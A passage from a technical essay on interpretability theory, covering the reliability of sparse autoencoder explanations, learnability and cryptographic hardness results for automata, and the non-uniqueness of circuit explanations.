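The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably more than noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a similar test five times on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The score had a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. But Chanin could not use the score to distinguish four variants of one SAE design after accounting for random differences between training runs. Chanin also could not check the score against known features, because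 the artificial data that provide such features contain no natural language.

These results do not show that the explanations are wrong. But *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found that even random directions can look meaningful, so a high score is weak evidence that training has found a feature the model uses. The test was also balanced, so many explanations for both SAEs could have been too broad without lowering their scores much.

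Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features but explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE feature can therefore have an accurate description without matching any of the features that produced the data.

### When the guarantees apply

All the bounds, like Angluin's random tests, assume that the texts are drawn independently at random from the distribution of interest. A corpus of ten million tokens contains far fewer than ten million independently drawn texts.

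The choice of sample can easily change a neuron's explanation. Yan and colleagues resampled an image collection 100 times with replacement and ran two explanation methods on each resample. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, a neuron's most common explanation appeared in an average of 67% of runs with one method and 79% with the other. For another network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 54% and 28%, respectively.

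They suggest reporting a set of concepts that together account for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the best concept, provided the best concept beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. But the proof assumes the runs are independent, and they all reuse one collection. If that collection lacks some kind of image, every run will miss it.

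The set of candidates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the texts used for scoring. An explainer that reads the examples and then writes a sentence has in effect chosen among all the sentences it could have written. If the sentence is scored on those same examples, the bound is 0.105 rather than 0.025. If it is scored on 10,000 fresh texts, there is only one candidate and the bound is 0.014. A revision loop loses this advantage if it scores each version on the same texts and uses the results to guide the next.

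Finally, the guarantee covers only the distribution that the texts came from. If no text is more than w times as common in a new distribution as in the old one, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most w. For example, suppose a unit is explained as firing on texts that end in "Tom", but it actually fires only on those that end in "Hello Tom". If one text in 10,000 ends in "Tom" without "Hello" before it, the error rate is 0.01%. In a collection where half the texts end that way, the error rate is 50%. There is no guarantee for texts that never occur in the original distribution.

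### The difficulty of finding a good explanation

A bound on the number of texts does not help find the best explanation. A computer can score 10,000 candidates one by one, but not 10⁹⁴. For automata, theorists have studied how much a more efficient search can achieve.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) summarises the earlier results. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a labelled sample is NP-complete. Li and Vazirani showed that finding one at most 9/8 as large as the smallest is also NP-complete.

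Letting the algorithm propose much larger automata does not help either. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every n-state automaton by proposing automata with at most nᵅ states, for any fixed α.

These results leave open whether another kind of surrogate would be easier to find. Requiring a short, readable form can make a problem hard. For example, a unit might fire when all the yes-or-no conditions on either of two lists are met. Finding a rule of exactly this form from random examples is NP-hard, but Pitt and Valiant showed that the problem becomes easy if the learner can write the rule as a longer list of conditions, each with at most two alternatives.

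Kearns and Valiant proved that no such change of form makes automata efficiently learnable in general, if certain encryption schemes are secure. Their theorem covers every surrogate that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including neural networks. Under the same assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee predictions even slightly better than chance for every distribution of examples.

The proof turns code-breaking into a learning problem:

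1. In a public-key code such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it efficiently.
2. An attacker can therefore choose messages and encrypt them, which provides any number of examples of encrypted texts labelled with the last bit of the original message.
3. A learner that predicts this bit slightly better than chance on new encrypted texts can be used to recover whole messages, by an earlier theorem about RSA.
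4. With the secret key built in, a fairly small automaton can compute the bit, provided each example includes some extra calculations and is written out many times in a row.

An efficient learner for automata would therefore break the code. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine the bit approximately, so the obstacle is computing time.

Membership queries remove this obstacle for deterministic automata. Using these queries and random tests, L* learns an approximately correct automaton in polynomial time. In the code-breaking problem, L* can query strings whose repeated copies do not match. A small automaton cannot check that all the copies are identical, so which of these strings it accepts can reveal how it works.

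In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, under the same cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict all context-free languages, even with membership queries. Their proof uses codes that stay secure even if an attacker can have other encrypted texts of their choice decrypted before trying to break a new one. Those decryptions correspond to membership queries. Clark's query algorithm does not contradict this result because it learns only some context-free languages.

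The same theorem covers unions of finite automata, which is relevant to units with several unrelated meanings. If a unit has m meanings and an n-state automaton recognises each one, a single automaton for the whole unit may need nᵐ states. For a fixed m, this is polynomial in n, so L* remains theoretically efficient. If the number of meanings can grow, membership queries no longer guarantee efficient learning.

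Each theorem holds if any one of three problems is hard: decrypting RSA without the key, recognising squares in arithmetic modulo a product of two unknown primes, or factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

As of 2026, the difficulty of all three problems is still an unproven assumption. A fast factoring method would solve all of them, and Shor's algorithm provides one for a sufficiently large quantum computer, so the results apply only to learners on ordinary computers. A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would remove this evidence that learning is hard, but it would not by itself give a way to learn automata. Kearns and Valiant also extended their argument to other codes that are simple to decrypt with the key.

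These are worst-case results, and the hard examples are encrypted messages rather than ordinary prose. Nobody has shown that typical units in language models behave like decryption functions. However, Kearns and Valiant proved the same result for simplified neural networks with a fixed number of layers, so a network can contain a unit whose firing is infeasible to predict from random examples.

The benefit of membership queries also depends on being able to test unnatural strings. Angluin and Kharitonov note that if the learner can ask only about strings from a restricted set, automata can become hard to learn again. A researcher who runs the model only on realistic text may therefore lose L*'s guarantee of efficient learning.

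## What activations and weights inside the network add

The query algorithms and sample bounds use only the number a unit returns for each text. A researcher running an open model can also read every weight and every other activation. That access might make a firing set easier to identify, and it can show how the unit's activity affects the rest of the model, which the firing set doesn't determine.

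### Examples that come with a record of the computation

Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) showed in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that a learner can do this if each pair comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps the computation took. The learner can then run a candidate program for that many steps and discard it if it has not given the right answer. Without a limit, the learner can't rule out a program that is still running, because it might give the right answer later.

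They also proved that input-output pairs alone are enough when the whole class of functions has a suitable limit on running time, as is true of functions computable in polynomial time. A transformer's forward pass has such a limit, so a unit's activation function belongs to a learnable class. Convergence may still be far too slow to be useful. No polynomial-sized set of examples is always enough to identify the function, even if the function is computable in linear time and the learner watches the machine's outward behaviour at every step.

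*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes two results from 2026 in which a learner gets extra information with each positive example of a language. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas proved that a learner shown each accepted string with the states the machine passes through can identify any finite automaton, deterministic pushdown automaton or Turing machine in the limit. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade instead labelled each prefix with whether it is in the language and which next tokens can still lead to a string in the language. These labels also let a learner identify every regular language.

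Both kinds of record are large, because the first needs a name for every state and the second has 2ᵏ⁺¹ possible labels for an alphabet of k tokens. Charikar and colleagues asked how small the record can be and whether it has to come from a machine. In their model, each language has a colouring that gives every prefix one of a fixed set of marks. The learner sees a string together with the marks of all its prefixes.

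### Marks that separate two list units

The list units, L∞ (lists of any length) and Lₙ (lists of up to n items), show how marks can help where positive examples alone fail. Charikar and colleagues mark a prefix with the number of tokens that could come next on the way to some member of the language, plus one if the prefix is itself a member. With every list item written as a, the marks for L₃ and L∞ are:

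| Prefix | Mark in L₃ | Mark in L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 2 |
| aaa | 1 | 2 |

The automaton for L₃ has one state for each number of items from zero to three, and a dead state for everything else. Each mark belongs to a state. The state for three items gets a 1 because the list is in L₃ but no item can follow.

If the target is L₃, the string aaa comes with the marks 1, 2, 2, 1. This one example identifies L₃, because L₁ and L₂ do not contain the string and its final mark would be 2 in every larger language in the family. If the target is L∞, a string of n a's with a final mark of 2 rules out Lₙ. Identification by enumeration, applied to strings and marks together, therefore reaches L∞ and stays there.

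The same marks work for any countable collection of non-empty languages. Suppose L is smaller than L′, and z is a string in L′ but not in L.

- If some continuation of z is in L, the learner will see that longer string. At the prefix z, the mark under L is lower than the mark under L′, because z is a member only of L′.
- If no continuation of z is in L, take the longest prefix w of z that does have one. The next token of z is a dead end in L but not in L′, so the mark at w is lower under L. The learner will see w as part of some string in L.

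In both cases, a positive example eventually refutes the guess that is too large. Charikar and colleagues also extend Angluin's condition to any colouring. A collection is identifiable if and only if each language L in it has a finite subset T such that every smaller language in the collection either lacks some string in T or contains a string that is marked differently under L.

This scheme needs k + 1 marks, or 50,258 for GPT-2's vocabulary. Two marks are enough if all the languages are regular and infinite. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, reduced the requirement further, to one red or blue mark at the end of each string, for any countable collection of infinite languages. They go through all pairs in which L is smaller than L′, and for each pair they choose a string in L that is longer than any chosen before.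 That string is red in L and blue in L′, and every string they never choose is blue.

These colours depend on which other languages are in the collection. Charikar and colleagues proved that there is also a single two-colour scheme for all infinite languages that works for every countable collection. But no such scheme with a fixed number of colours can be defined explicitly, in the technical sense of being a Borel map.

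The two-colour results show how little extra information is needed in principle. But the colours are a code that the teacher and learner have agreed on, and a red mark on a chosen string reveals nothing about how a machine would process that string.

### The unit's own activations as marks

A researcher already knows whether the unit fires on each prefix, which is a simple kind of mark. Charikar and colleagues proved that these marks are enough if, for every candidate language, any string outside it can be extended to a string inside it. Many units plausibly meet this condition. For example, if a unit fires on "Tom" after "Hello" whatever came earlier, adding "Hello Tom" to the end of any text will activate it.

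For such units, an activating text can include tokens that rule out a wrong explanation. In the text "Dear Tom, Hello Tom", the unit does not activate on the first "Tom", which refutes the explanation that it activates on every "Tom". The learner does not need texts whose last token fails to activate the unit, but it does need the complete activating text, with the unit's activation labeled on every token.

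These marks don't help with the list family. Every non-empty prefix of a list is also a list, so the unit is active throughout, whether or not it has a limit. The units that track balanced brackets also break the condition, because nothing can repair a stray closing bracket.

### Why hidden states are poorer marks

The activation vectors inside a left-to-right model fit the formal definition of a colouring, because the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. The theorems give little reason to expect these vectors to identify a firing set, even though they contain far more information than a choice between two colours.

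The learner in these theorems knows which marks each candidate language would produce, and it rejects any candidate whose marks differ from those it observes. An explanation such as "fires on lists of up to twelve items" implies nothing about the vectors in the model, so the vectors cannot refute it unless the researcher adds a theory of how the model represents list length.

The learner of Peng and colleagues does not need such a theory, because it can copy the transitions from the sequence of states. This works because states recur. But vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers seldom repeat exactly from one text to another, so an automaton with one state per vector would only list the texts seen so far. Someone has to decide which vectors count as the same state. Automata extraction does this by dividing hidden states into regions, but a wrong division can merge texts that the unit treats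 differently.

Marks can also be wrong. Charikar and colleagues allow up to ℓ wrong marks per string, and correct these errors by making any difference between two languages show up in more than 2ℓ marks. Their construction uses about 8k^(2ℓ+1) marks, where k is the vocabulary size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, correcting a single error takes about 10¹⁵ marks. Hidden states have a different problem, because every vector mixes information that matters to the unit with much that does not.

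The most useful mark in the list example records that no further item can lead to a member. A model has no evident reason to compute this for its units, but it does compute something similar for its own output. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* points out that when a language model generates text by sampling only from its most likely tokens, the permitted tokens at each step are exactly the ones that can come next. These tokens describe the language the model generates, not the set of texts that activate one of its units.

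The same paper also proves that learning finite automata approximately is as hard as breaking certain codes, even when every prefix comes with accurate labels for its membership and its possible next symbols. The proof takes an automaton A that reads strings of N bits and builds a new one that reads strings of N + 1 bits. The new automaton accepts a string if A accepts its first N bits or if its last bit is 1.

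Every string that ends in 1 is therefore a positive example. Before the Nth bit, both next symbols are possible and no prefix is a member, so the labels contain no information. After the Nth bit, the label for the symbol 0 shows whether A accepts. Each richly labelled example therefore contains only one useful bit, the same one an ordinary labelled example would supply.

Sometimes the labels help a great deal. If membership requires certain bits to have fixed values, one positive example reveals all of them, because only one next symbol is possible at each of those positions. With ordinary labels, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to N.

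The weights determine a neuron's activation on every text, so in one sense a researcher who has them has nothing left to identify. But the researcher still needs a description that a person can read, and a record of the network's computation helps only if it makes that description easier to find.

### Two neurons with the same firing set and opposite effects

Access to the weights matters more for finding out what a neuron is used for. A neuron has input weights, which determine its activation, and separate output weights. At each token, the model multiplies the output weights by the activation and adds the result to the token's vector.

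Reversing the signs of a neuron's output weights doesn't change its activation on any given text, because its input comes only from earlier steps of the computation. A neuron that fires on "don't stop" will therefore fire on the same texts, at every threshold, in a copy of the model with those signs reversed. Neither activating examples nor any query limited to the neuron's activation can distinguish the two models.

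Suppose a neuron fires on "don't stop", and an altered copy fires on the same text but has output weights with the opposite sign. The two neurons have opposite effects. If the activation is 4 and the original's output weights have a dot product of 0.5 with the vector that the model uses to score "now" as the next token, the original raises that score by 2, leaving aside later layers and normalisation. This multiplies the odds of "now" by about 7.4, while the altered neuron divides them by the same amount. "Fires on 'don't stop'" perfectly explains when either neuron fires, but a researcher who used it to predict the effect of switching one off could get the direction wrong.

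SAE features have the same two sides, as Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, emphasise. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds. Liu and Deng compare these weights with other parts of the model to answer four questions without running any text:

- Which input tokens have vectors that would activate the feature?
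- Which output tokens does the feature make more likely?
- How does it change what its token looks for in the next attention layer?
- How does it change how much attention its token receives there?

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it is most closely tied to are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer met this definition in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set using a single layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed with other cut-offs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers were tied to output tokens, while over half of those in the final layer were. The input side showed the reverse pattern.

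Liu and Deng then set individual features to zero on texts that activate them. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top output token more than removing a matched feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. Features that the weights linked to attention also had much larger effects on attention than matched ones. These tests support the claims about what features write, but they don't test the claims about which input tokens activate a feature, because removing a feature changes only later computation in the network.

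### Descriptions from weights and circuits

Weights alone are enough to describe when a feature fires only if context matters little. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what an MLP layer does to its input. Their method, WeightLens, lists the tokens that the weights connect most strongly to a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

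Activating examples show that a feature fired after a long prefix, but not which part of the prefix mattered. For features that depend on context, the CircuitLens method addresses this by calculating how much each earlier token contributed to an activation through each attention head and hiding the tokens that contributed little. The texts that activated one feature in Gemma-2-2B had no clear common pattern until CircuitLens hid the irrelevant tokens. The texts then turned out to refer to things already mentioned or marked by words such as "this" or "former".

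CircuitLens also traces which of the next 15 generated tokens a feature influenced. One feature in layer 21 activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A description of its activating texts would miss most of that role.

Every method, including those based on activating examples, scored low on how well its descriptions predicted a feature's influence on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because other parts of the model can serve the same function, so changing one transcoder feature seldom changes the output much.

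### Testing both ends of a feature

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, presented DAFI, an agent that writes three explanations for each SAE feature. One covers the texts that activate the feature, one covers the tokens it promotes, and one covers how the two are connected. The agent tests each explanation separately and revises whichever fails:

- For the input, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. At least 80% of each group must behave as predicted.
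- For the output, the agent changes the feature's activation and measures which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains credit for promoted tokens it covers and loses credit for suppressed ones.
- For the connection, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports it.

DAFI can also work without a corpus by putting every vocabulary token into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. These are membership queries about two-token texts. When DAFI started from one such template, its input score after revision was 88.5%, compared with 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples.

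The input and output explanations both passed for 215 of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B. Liu and colleagues then compared the two meanings:

| Relation | Share of features | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

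The 70.7% figure for features whose two meanings differ depends on how strictly "different" is defined. A language model helped with the classification, and someone else might count tourism and holiday destinations as one topic. Predicting the next word can also involve turning one concept into another, since a text about trucks often continues with words such as "freight". Still, the input explanations for these features were well tested, and most of them did not state what the feature promotes.

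### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Looking inside the network can also produce too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

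Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both of the common ways. In one, they looked for circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own) and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

In the other search, the researchers began with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

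When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers left out the largest circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

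Apart from the noise the researchers added, XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per network, up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations. The circuit count may also include circuits that differ only by a redundant neuron. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but say someone would have to show why the problem disappears. They add that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

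Two automata for the same firing set may look different, but they accept exactly the same texts, so choosing either one is harmless. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, however, give the same output but differ in which neurons produce it.

### Explanation as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general problem of inference. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar result in interpretability, where a simple classifier could partly infer the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

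The proposed remedy is to state three things before looking for an explanation. They are a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore.

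Explaining a single unit is a special case in which each question is whether the unit fires on a given text, E is the hypothesis class, and L(e) is the error rate from the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Those questions alone cannot distinguish the two neurons with opposite output weights. Also asking what happens to the output if the neuron is set to zero does distinguish them. In general, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that are correct on every question, and allowing new kinds of explanation can only increase it.

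If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It also recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and some kinds of randomisation need no retraining.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

A pragmatic reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. If several explanations each let researchers predict and control a network's behaviour, they can use whichever is most convenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this view, but points out that an explanation that looks useful still needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate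 of its uncertainty.

DAFI is a small example of the pragmatic standard, because its explanations were useful without anyone having to show that they were the only correct ones. Liu and colleagues used them to choose which features to amplify when steering a model towards 500 given concepts. Across different levels of selectivity, the chosen features scored 23% better overall than unselected features and 31% better than features chosen by an earlier output-based score.

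The reply is weaker when an explanation predicts a behaviour but isn't enough to control it. All the XOR explanations predict the output correctly, so prediction gives no reason to prefer any of them. But suppose a researcher tries to remove a behaviour by deleting one circuit that is sufficient for it. If another sufficient circuit shares none of the deleted parts, the behaviour may continue. An explanation that names only the first circuit would pass every test of prediction but leave out information the researcher needs to remove the behaviour.
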